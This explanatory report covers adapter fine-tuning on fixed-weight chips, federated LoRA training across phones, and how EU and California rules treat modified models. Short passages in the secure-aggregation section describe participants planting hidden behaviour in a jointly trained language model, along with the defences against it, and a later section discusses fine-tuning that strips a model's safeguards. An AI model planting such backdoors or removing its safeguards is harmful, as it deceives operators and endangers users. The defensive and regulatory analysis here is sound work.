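AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas on 6 August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on later conditions, according to AMD's quarterly filing, as reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD wants to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. It hasn't named any products or dates, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (ixbt.com, 2026).

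This combination could suit adapters well, because a GPU in the same server could hold a copy of the chip's exact weights, train an adapter against them and pass it to the fixed chip to run. AMD hasn't proposed this use, and its announcement doesn't mention adapters.

Before the sale, Bajic expected Taalas to release a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in spring 2026 and a much larger model on a second generation of chips, HC2, in the winter. AMD mentioned neither in its announcement. HC2 would use standard 4-bit numbers, which would bring the base model closer to the conditions under which adapters are known to train well. It would also hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips. Each chip would store the adapter for its own layers, so the space for adapters would grow with the size of the model.

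## Federated fine-tuning across phones and other consumer devices

One person's phone holds little data for training. In Geyko's experiment, a user's whole history came to 405 records. Federated fine-tuning lets many devices train one shared adapter without collecting their data in one place. Each device trains on its owner's records and sends back only the resulting changes to the adapter.

Google has used federated training for years to improve next-word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on training Gboard's language models with extra privacy protection. Those networks had a few million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the models that Zheng and Geyko trained on phones. According to *FwdLLM* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023), about 10,000 devices are available at any moment in Google's system, and each training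 round uses about 1% of them.

### One round

Every device downloads the base model once. At the start of a round, the server chooses some devices that are idle and have enough battery, and sends them the current adapter. Each device runs LoRA training on its own records for a few steps and uploads the change in A and B. The server averages the changes, weighting each by the number of records behind it, and adds the result to the adapter:

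new adapter = old adapter + Σ (nᵢ/n) × Δᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of records on device i, n is the total number of records in the round, and Δᵢ is the device's change. If a round has only two phones, one with 300 records and the other with 100, their changes count for 75% and 25%. Researchers call this federated averaging, or FedAvg.

Devices send only the low-rank matrices, as *FISGuard* (2026) describes, which keeps the traffic manageable. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model takes 84 MB at 16 bits per weight. On the 10-megabit-per-second connection that Xu and colleagues assume, a phone would upload it in 67 seconds. The full model would take about three and a half hours.

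### Averaging adapters is not averaging models

An adapter changes the model by the product BA, and the average of two products generally differs from the product of the two averages. For example, suppose two devices each train a rank-1 adapter with a scale s of 1 on a layer with a single weight. One finishes with B = 1 and A = 1, the other with B = −1 and A = −1, so both adapters add 1 to the weight. The server averages the factors, gets 0 for both, and sends out an adapter that adds nothing. Further training can't repair this adapter, because each factor's gradient is zero when the other factor is zero.

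For two devices with equal amounts of data, the error is

(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)/2 − B̄Ā = (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)/4

where the bars mark averages. In the example it equals 2 × 2/4 = 1, which is the whole change. Real runs are less extreme, because all devices start a round from the same adapter and their factors differ only by what each has learned since. The error is then a product of two small differences. It grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps between averages, and faster if the devices' data pull in different directions.

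The simplest remedy is therefore to average after every step. Federated averaging lets devices take many steps alone to reduce traffic, but training with adapters already involves much less traffic. Xu and colleagues compared the two schedules on twelve combinations of model and task, and averaging after every step reached the target accuracy sooner on ten.

Another remedy is to give every device the same frozen A and train only B. Then A₁ − A₂ is zero, so the average is exact. But this limits the possible changes to a narrow range, as in Infer-ZO while its V stays fixed.

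The server can also multiply out each device's BA, average the resulting full-size matrices, and compute the closest adapter of the original rank. In the example this gives the right answer, 1. Stacking avoids this approximation. The server places the devices' B matrices side by side and their A matrices on top of one another, and the product of the two stacks is exactly the sum of the separate changes. But the ranks add up, so ten devices with rank-16 adapters produce one of rank 160. The server can merge this larger adapter into the base model, but then every phone has to download a new base model, and a chip with fixed weights couldn't use it.

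### Devices with different ranks

A phone with little memory may train an adapter of rank 4 while a newer phone trains one of rank 8. Their matrices have different shapes, so the server can't average them number by number. Filling the missing rows and columns with zeros makes the shapes match but weakens what the larger adapter learned. Averaging these two adapters halves the larger one's extra rows and columns, so their product falls to a quarter of its original size, whereas averaging the products of the matrices would keep half.

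Adapters of different ranks have A and B matrices of different shapes, which can't be averaged directly. Methods that work with the product BA avoid this problem because BA has the same shape at any rank. FlexLoRA (2024) averages the products and reduces the result to the rank each device can handle. FLoRA (2024) stacks the devices' A and B matrices instead of averaging them.

*EdgeFlowerTune* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of mixing adapters of ranks 4 and 8, which were brought to a common shape before averaging. On three question-answering tasks, the mixed adapters scored 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points below adapters with a uniform rank of 8. Part of that loss may come from the smaller adapters' lower capacity rather than the averaging.

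### Forward passes from many phones

Xu and colleagues designed FwdLLM for phones whose NPUs came with software for inference only. The server sends each phone the current adapter and some random seeds. The phone uses a seed to generate a small random change to the adapter, then estimates the gradient on its own data as MeZO does, except that it only adds the change, while MeZO also subtracts it. The server averages the estimates from all the phones. For RoBERTa-large, LoRA training with backpropagation took 5.1 GB of memory, while inference took 1.5 GB.

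Forward-only training suits a large group of devices better than backpropagation does, because its main weakness is random noise, which shrinks as more phones test more directions. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of participants from 1 to 500, FwdLLM's training time fell from 564 minutes to 10. With backpropagation, the time stopped improving after about five participants. To save work, FwdLLM's server also discards seeds whose directions are almost perpendicular to the previous round's gradient, and it asks for more directions as training goes on, until the estimates from different phones agree closely enough.

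In the largest test, LLaMA-7B with 4-bit weights sorted news articles into four topics with 85.8% accuracy, using 4.0 GB of memory. Backpropagation at 16 bits on a data-centre GPU reached 89.7%. Xu and colleagues report a federated training time of 0.19 hours on phone CPUs over 130 rounds, or about 5 seconds per round, but they also report 22.1 seconds for a single forward pass of the same model on a batch of eight texts. These figures are consistent only if the timed texts were much longer than the news articles, which they cut to 64 tokens.

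Xu and colleagues emulated a fleet of phones on two GPU servers, using speeds from a Google Pixel 7 Pro phone and a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer board. The NPU time for LLaMA, 0.07 hours, is an estimate because no phone NPU could run the model.

Much of FwdLLM's reported advantage also depends on its using the NPU while its rivals could use only the CPU. With ALBERT, a small language model, FwdLLM took 70 minutes on the NPU and 736 on the CPU to complete the news task, while the fastest backpropagation method took 86 on the CPU. Zheng's system has since run the backward pass on a phone NPU, so the comparison might differ on phones like those.

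Like MeZO, FwdLLM seems to work poorly on harder tasks. In *Beyond End-to-End*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to fine-tune three models to sort messages into 20 categories. The smallest model reached 63.7% accuracy, but the other two never exceeded 5%, the rate expected from guessing.

### Updates under 18 kilobytes

MeZO saves memory by storing a seed instead of a random direction, and this can also reduce network traffic. A device sends only the seed and the slope of the loss along that direction, and any other device can rebuild the step from these two numbers. In *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this to train all of a model's weights while exchanging less than 18 kilobytes per round, about 4,700 times less than the 84 MB adapter.

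Rebuilding the steps takes time, however. If 50 devices take 200 steps each in 30 rounds, a device that joins afterwards has 300,000 steps to replay. Qin and colleagues estimated more than 60 hours for this on an Apple M2 laptop chip. Their system, FedKSeed, avoids the delay by letting devices draw only from a fixed pool of K seeds. The server keeps one running total aⱼ for each seed, and a device computes the current model as

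w = w₀ − η(a₁z₁ + … + a_K z_K)

where w₀ holds the original weights, zⱼ is the direction generated by seed j, and η is the learning rate. A returning device never needs more than K updates. The server doesn't have to store the model at all.

This also removes the averaging problem. All devices move along the same K directions, so adding up their slopes gives exactly the average of their models. But the method rewrites the base weights at every step, as MeZO does on a whole model, which rules out a chip like the HC1. Xu and colleagues object that rebuilding the model still takes hundreds of seconds. Qin and colleagues report scores 7.26% higher on average than the best practical alternative on tasks the model hadn't trained on. The scores measure the overlap between the model's text and a reference answer.

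### Fitting the model into phone memory

Limited memory reduces the quality of the shared model as well as the number of people who can take part, because the model can't learn from the data on excluded phones. When Wu and colleagues excluded the devices that couldn't hold the training job, BERT's accuracy on restaurant reviews fell by 8.5 percentage points, or by 11.8 when the data were uneven. *CooperLLM* (Sun and Li, 2026) emulated 200 devices with 4 to 64 GB of memory. Only a quarter could train LLaMA-7B with LoRA on texts of 1,000 tokens, and none could on texts of 8,000.

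Wu and colleagues' system, ChainFed, trains a few neighbouring adapters at a time. The device loads the layers below them one after another, runs each forward and releases its memory. It computes a loss directly after the adapters in training, by attaching the model's output layer there, and runs the backward pass only through those layers. The group then moves up by one layer and training continues. An adapter trained this way could easily learn something that suits its own loss and harms the layers above, so the device adds a second loss:

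loss = local loss + λ × global loss

To compute the global loss, the device skips the remaining large layers and passes the data through only their adapters and the output layer. Without the global loss, the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, fell by an average of 13.7 points on two classification tasks.

With six adapters at a time, ChainFed cut the peak memory for LLaMA2-7B from 27.1 GB to about 6.3 GB. Most of the 27.1 GB is the base model, apparently stored at 32 bits per weight. Dettmers and colleagues fitted a 7-billion-weight base model into about 5 GB by quantizing it, so a fairer comparison would start from 4-bit weights. ChainFed and quantization might well work together.

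Some of the reported accuracy gains are also less impressive than they look. The headline gain of 46.46 points is an average over eight tests, and in six of them the rival method ran out of memory and was given the score of an untrained model. Against FedRA, a method that did run on the same model, the gain was 10.8 points. ChainFed also beat ordinary end-to-end training, which Wu and colleagues included as an upper limit. They attribute this to leaving the lowest layers unchanged, although poorly tuned end-to-end runs could produce the same result. They describe their test system as a set of real devices but name none of them, and one test had 10,000 participants, so much of the system was probably emulated.

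CooperLLM is designed to reduce the noise in forward-only training. A copy of the model in the cloud trains by backpropagation on public data from the same field as the phones' data. The cloud server collects the directions in which that copy's weights move, and the phones mix them with their own random directions. Each phone then returns only the difference between two losses, and a nearby server rebuilds the gradient from it.

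On news articles, CooperLLM scored 87.6% with DistilBERT, compared with 85.6% for FwdLLM, and reached its accuracy about 3.3 times faster. Sun and Li also report an 8.8-times speed-up, but that is relative to fine-tuning all the weights. On film and restaurant reviews, CooperLLM led by 23 points. However, full fine-tuning by backpropagation scored 48.8% on this two-way choice, worse than guessing, so at least some of the competing methods had unsuitable settings. Sun and Li also don't compare CooperLLM with the cloud copy trained on the public data alone, without any phones, which would be the most informative comparison.

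The guidance from the cloud is as large as the model. For 7 billion weights at 4 bits, it is 3.5 GB, which takes about 47 minutes to download at 10 megabits per second. Sun and Li send it layer by layer while the phone computes, which hides the delay but doesn't reduce data use. They tested this on GPUs and Jetson boards.

### A test on real phones

EdgeFlowerTune appears to be the only one of these projects with complete federated runs on phones.

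| System | What each device computes | What it sends | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FwdLLM | Forward passes with altered adapters | Estimated adapter gradient | GPU servers, with speeds from a phone and a Jetson board |
| FedKSeed | Forward passes with altered weights | Seeds and slopes | Timings from a laptop chip and a server GPU |
| ChainFed | Training of a few adapters at a time | Those adapters | Unnamed devices, probably emulated in part |
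| CooperLLM | Forward passes along partly guided directions | A loss difference | GPUs and Jetson boards |
| EdgeFlowerTune | LoRA training | Adapters | Four phone models and Jetson boards |

Geng and colleagues used Jetson Orin Nano boards and four Android phones with 6 to 16 GB of memory. Several physical devices simulated 100 participants, ten of which trained in each round. The main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. They left out iPhones because iOS stops background programs that use a lot of memory.

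The clearest result is that devices improved more by training together than alone. On the three question-answering tasks, federated averaging achieved 85 to 90% of the improvement from training on all the data in one place, while devices training alone on their own share of the data achieved 27 to 52%. The next table covers SocialIQA, a test of social common sense on which the model scored 56.0% before fine-tuning and 68.1% after centralized training.

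| Method | Best accuracy (%) | Hours to reach 66% | Data exchanged (GB) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, rank 8 | 66.6 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the shared adapter | 67.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 3.5 |
| Ranks 4 and 8 mixed | 66.1 | 29.9 | 91.4 | 2.6 |
| Split training | 66.4 | 1.3 | 31.0 | 1.2 |

In split training, the phone keeps only the first layer of the model and a server trains the rest. At every step, the phone sends its activations to the server and receives gradients. This is fast because the server does nearly all the computation, but the activations are computed from private text and may reveal some of it to the server. Split training was also the only method that could train Gemma 3 1B, Google's model of 1 billion weights, because the others ran out of memory. Zheng and Geyko trained models three to four times larger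 on phones, so the other methods probably failed because the phones were older and the software doesn't compress the base model.

The hours in the table need caution. For one and the same task and method, Geng and colleagues give 1.06 hours in one experiment and 158 in another. Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, and they show how the ordinary troubles of a phone fleet affect each method:

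- **Dropouts.** When half the participants dropped out, federated averaging took 83% longer, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The model scored about 34% on a test where guessing gives 25%, though, so it had little to lose.
- **Slow devices.** A round lasts until its slowest phone finishes. Training took 20 hours on a fleet of Jetson boards and 156 hours on an even mix of boards and phones.
- **Slow links.** Geng and colleagues repeatedly cut the Wi-Fi speed to a half and then a quarter. Split training took 59% longer, while the methods that send adapters slowed by about 2% or less.

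Their participants held equal shares of the data, unlike real users. When Xu and colleagues made the shares uneven, FwdLLM's accuracy on news articles fell by up to 3.8%. Heat would also slow a real fleet, since Zheng's uncooled phone had to pause about a third of the time.

None of these studies identifies a company that fine-tunes a billion-weight language model this way for its customers. Geng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its feasibility on real devices remained unclear. But a phone maker could do this without announcing it, so it's impossible to tell from public sources whether anyone does.

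### Secure aggregation

Keeping the data on the phone doesn't keep it secret. Researchers have recovered training text from gradients, and others have worked out whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack that *FISGuard* aims to prevent. Secure aggregation hides each device's update from the server and reveals only the sum of the updates.

Suppose three phones have updates of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. Each pair of phones agrees in secret on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If phones 1 and 2 agree on 7, phones 1 and 3 on −4, and phones 2 and 3 on 3, the server receives

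- 0.2 + 7 − 4 = 3.2 from phone 1
- −0.1 − 7 + 3 = −4.1 from phone 2
- 0.5 + 4 − 3 = 1.5 from phone 3

The random numbers cancel in the total, leaving the true sum of 0.6. If phone 3 loses its connection, they no longer cancel, and the server gets −0.9 instead of 0.1. Practical protocols have the phones exchange pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the phones still connected can help remove the leftover numbers. This adds traffic to every round.

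Xu and colleagues expect FwdLLM to work with secure aggregation, and FedKSeed should too, since its server needs only a total for each seed. Stacking, however, needs each device's adapter separately. CooperLLM's server rebuilds each phone's gradient individually, so it would need a different design to work with secure aggregation.

Secure aggregation prevents anyone from inspecting individual contributions for harmful changes. Researchers have shown that a small share of participants can plant hidden behaviour in a jointly trained language model through the updates they send. The main defences limit how much any participant can change, compare contributions with one another, or test the result.

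Clipping caps the size of each update. If 999 phones send 0.01 and one sends 10, the average is about 0.02, twice what it would be without the outlier. With a cap of 0.02, the average is 0.01001. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so each phone has to prove cryptographically that its update is within the cap. Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise, so that the final model would be almost the same without any one person's data. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version for federated LoRA. The noise also makes it harder for one phone to steer the model, but it lowers accuracy.

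A server that can read the individual updates can take their median instead of their average, so that a few extreme values have little effect. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so a compromise is to divide 1,000 phones into 50 groups of 20 and take the median of the group averages. Each person's update is then hidden among 20 instead of 1,000.

Finally, the operator can test each new adapter before sending it out and return to an earlier one if it fails. This works whatever the phones sent, but the tests can miss behaviour that appears only with an unusual input. The operator also couldn't trace such behaviour to the phone responsible, because the server never received that phone's update in readable form.

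## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A phone maker that trains a shared adapter across its customers' phones has changed a model. The Act's preamble mentions that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when doing so makes them the new model's provider.

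The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The test and its fallbacks

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, and presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

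One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which full fine-tuning would reach after about 12 trillion tokens, roughly eight million times as much text as Zheng's overnight job on a phone. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so full fine-tuning of a model of any size reaches the threshold after about a third as much text as the original training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifiers of large models would have crossed a fixed one after much less text than modifiers of small models.

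Many developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the figure uses a fallback:

- a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for an ordinary general-purpose model
- a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The fallback, a third of that figure, is usually stricter than a third of the model's actual training compute. For an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the actual threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the fallback. A developer who keeps the training compute secret therefore makes the rule stricter for people who build on the model, unless those people can work out the compute from the number of weights and training tokens.

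The second fallback depends on a threshold that may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. If the Commission raises the figure, the fallback will rise too.

### What a modifier above the line must do

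For an ordinary model, the duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document the change and the new training data, adopt a copyright policy for that data and publish a summary of the data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. A modifier who releases the model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

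If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties seem to cover the whole modified model, since the guidelines limit only the documentation and copyright duties to the modification.

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at first and called it "primarily forward-looking". The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, had made a similar assumption in the consultation draft. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the office knew of no existing modification that would subject the modifier to the systemic-risk duties.

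### Counting the compute

For an ordinary model, training compute means the operations that contribute directly to updating its weights. For a model with systemic risk, it also includes other work that improves the model, such as generating private synthetic training data. Modifiers may estimate training compute with any method they judge accurate to within 30%, and the European Commission suggests two methods.

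The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the work used. In the Commission's example, 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The method also works for a phone's neural processor. An analog array has no peak speed in FLOP, so its owner would have to use the second method.

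The architecture method counts the operations the model needs. For a large transformer, it gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 counts two operations for each multiply-add in the forward product, the input gradient and the weight gradient. LoRA skips the last of these for the frozen matrices, so its real figure is close to 4 × P × D. The standard formula overstates a LoRA run by half, which is just outside the 30% margin.

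The Commission also excludes the recomputation of activations, so the extra forward pass that checkpointing adds on phones doesn't count. All operations count equally whatever their precision.

The guidelines don't mention forward-only training, and their general formula assumes that each forward pass has a backward pass. Applied literally to MeZO, the formula would count two forward and two backward passes per step, about three times the compute actually used. But the guidelines' definition of training compute covers MeZO, because both of its forward passes contribute directly to the update. So do all the model copies in evolution strategies, even those with poor scores. The Commission treats synthetic data similarly. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

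Forward-only training on an inference chip counts as training under the EU's rule. The Commission leaves evaluations out of the compute total, but that exclusion covers only diagnostic work that doesn't improve the model, so it wouldn't cover these forward passes.

Merging the adapter into the model doesn't change the result, because the Commission's test depends on compute and on the effect of the change.

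### Who the modifier is

The Commission wrote these rules for companies that fine-tune a model and then supply it to others, so the rules fit training on people's own phones less well. Someone who trains an adapter on her phone for her own use isn't a provider, however much compute she uses, because she doesn't supply a model commercially.

If an app maker trained the base model itself, the European Commission treats later training by the app maker, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle and not as a new model. If the app uses another company's open-weight model, the app maker is most likely to count as the modifier, because it chose the model and wrote the training software. But the user supplies the data and the training runs on the user's phone, and the Commission's guidelines don't cover adapters created there. Each user's adapter would probably count as a separate modification,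 far below the one-third threshold.

In federated training, many phones work on one adapter, so their compute should be added together. The guidelines don't cover this case either, but they usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider of a model developed for the consortium. By analogy, the company that runs the server would be the modifier. Not counting recomputation, about 1.6 million phones would each have to run Zheng's overnight job to reach the fallback threshold for an ordinary model. A large phone maker could use that many phones, although the known federated systems use far fewer at a time.

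Fine-tuning through a hosted service, where a customer uploads data and the host trains the model, raises the same problem. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change, which favours treating the host as the modifier. This factor is less useful for a chip such as the HC1, where a customer may control only the adapter.

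### Removing safeguards

The guidelines don't mention the removal of safeguards. Removing them can take a tiny fraction of the original training compute, so whoever does it wouldn't become a provider under the compute criterion. But that criterion is only an indicator of a significant change, and removing the safeguards of a very capable model could change its systemic risk significantly.

The Commission has left room to read the one-third threshold as either a strict rule or only an indicator. When it defined general-purpose models, it added explicit exceptions, so that a model below 10²³ FLOP can still qualify if it is capable enough, but it added no such exception for modifiers. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. This treats the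 indicator as the rule. But the guidelines also require a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, although it is uncertain whether it would.

The law firm Orrick noted in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure a modification below the one-third threshold complies if the modifier isn't a provider. The Commission reasoned that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how modifications above the threshold change systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its own risk assessment.

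Only providers of models with systemic risk must make that assessment, and they must continue it throughout the model's life, even if they have released the weights openly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, so it puts no duty on a modifier below the line. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told the Code's signatories that how people use a model can feed into the assessment. Developers of open-weight models can see little of that use, because the models run on other people's computers. The Commission can order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, but a recall doesn't delete copies that people have downloaded.

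Under the Act's model rules, providers of models without systemic risk have documentation and copyright duties but do not have to build in safeguards. Removing the safeguards from such a model therefore removes something those rules never required.

### Rules that apply at any amount of compute

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, meaning the finished products built on models. These rules depend on what a system does, not on how much compute went into it. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it as a chatbot can be the provider of the chatbot without being the provider of the model. Since 2 August 2026, such a company has had to make sure users know they're dealing with a machine.

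Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. For example, a firm might buy a general chatbot and train a small adapter so that it can rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's duties when it puts its own brand on another company's system, modifies it substantially or changes its purpose to a high-risk one. The new purpose may matter more than the adapter, because changing the purpose alone could make the firm a provider.

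The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that older systems will be covered only if their design changes significantly after those dates. Fine-tuning could therefore bring an older system under the rules, although the article doesn't discuss that case.

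The Omnibus also added a ban that matters for fine-tuned image and video models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), supplying a system is illegal if generating such material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

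Someone who offers a system with an adapter trained to produce this material falls under the first case, however short the training was. The developer of the original model isn't responsible for what the model does afterwards if training an adapter is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, an open-weight image model that a brief run can turn to this use might need safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The one-third rule doesn't settle whether adapter training counts, because it interprets a different part of the Act. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the ban existed.

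The ban covers systems, and it isn't clear that an adapter published as a separate file counts as one. The Act also exempts private individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal, so what they do with such a file at home falls mostly under national criminal law.

### The case for the rule

The European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Most fine-tuning changes a model's tone, format or knowledge of a narrow subject. Without a threshold, a five-person firm that trains an adapter on its customer letters and sells the result would need a copyright policy and a public summary of those letters. The AI Office would also have to supervise everyone who publishes an adapter.

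The burden on each firm would be smaller than this suggests, because the duties cover only the modification. For an ordinary model, they might require a few pages of documentation. The case for a high threshold is stronger for models with systemic risk, because a small firm that crossed it would have to carry out safety evaluations meant for the largest developers.

Compute is also easy to check. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment on the draft guidelines filed in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now. Developers already track compute to report their energy use, and the amount of training data is a worse guide to what a model can do. The comment also calls for an alternative test based on capabilities.

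### The case against it, and other tests

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, distillation (training a small model to copy a larger one) and specialised small models improve. It was criticising the thresholds used to classify models, but the one-third rule also relies on compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) described fine-tuning and distillation as legal loopholes in compute thresholds five months before the guidelines appeared. The Commission partly closed the fine-tuning loophole by requiring developers who start from existing weights to include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's cumulative total. The distillation loophole remains open because the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

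The rule for modifiers also leaves a gap near the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the company has to notify the Commission. An outsider who does the same further training doesn't become a provider under the indicative criterion, because the added compute is a sixth of the original. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. The Commission has published no rule for adding up modifications by different people when each is below a third.

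Hacker and Holweg, professors of law and operations management, propose the most developed alternative in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", in which the modifier checks whether the change creates or increases risks. They borrow an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Small firms would get simpler procedures but would still be liable for harm.

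Under the proposal, the original developer would test the base model on general benchmarks, and the modifier would test the changed model in its intended setting. If the changed model gives a harmful answer, investigators could give the same input to the base model. If the base model doesn't produce the answer, the modification probably caused it. An adapter makes this comparison easy, because removing it restores the original model.

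A test of consequences could catch a small fine-tuning run that removes safeguards, which a compute test would miss. Its weakness is that the modifier does the checking. A careless company might discover a problem this way, but someone who removes safeguards on purpose already knows the consequences and has no reason to report them. Small firms would also lose the certainty of a numerical threshold. One possible compromise is to apply the consequences test only to models with systemic risk, where a small change can do the most damage and fewer firms would be affected.

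The Commission's guidelines don't address liability for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for damage from defects. They want the directive and the AI Act to use the same definition of a substantial modification. If courts apply a broader one than the Commission does, a firm could owe compensation for a modified model even if it never had a provider's duties.

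### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and their recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

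None of these actions is known to concern a downstream modifier, and the Commission doesn't seem to have revised the one-third rule. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 2025. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and to take court rulings into account. For now, a modifier who stays below a third has the support of the Commission's guidelines but not of a court ruling.

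## Modified models under American state laws and China's rules

The European rule compares the compute used for a modification with that used for the original model. American state laws add the two together and compare the total with a fixed threshold. China's rules on generative AI set no compute threshold and put the duties on whoever offers the service to the public.

In one example, a ten-person firm downloads an open-weight model, trains a rank-16 adapter on its customer letters and sells the result as a writing assistant. The original developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and spent more than $100 million to train the model, while the firm used 10¹⁸ operations to train the adapter. In a variant, the adapter also makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

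### How California counts later training

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

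AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws, counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

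The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so training on a chip that multiplies in 8-bit integers counts too. The law has no rule for analog arrays, whose multiplications are neither integer nor floating-point. The models that phones can train are far below the threshold anyway. By the European Commission's formula, a model with 4 billion weights would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ training tokens to reach it, more than a hundred times the text in the Commission's example.

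The example firm's assistant is probably a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original training run. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", and the firm isn't one. That term covers only someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to pass the threshold. The firm used a hundred-millionth of that amount.

Counting the original run towards the firm's total as well would fit badly with the words "has used" and with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". One could still argue for it, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the rule for adding up compute.

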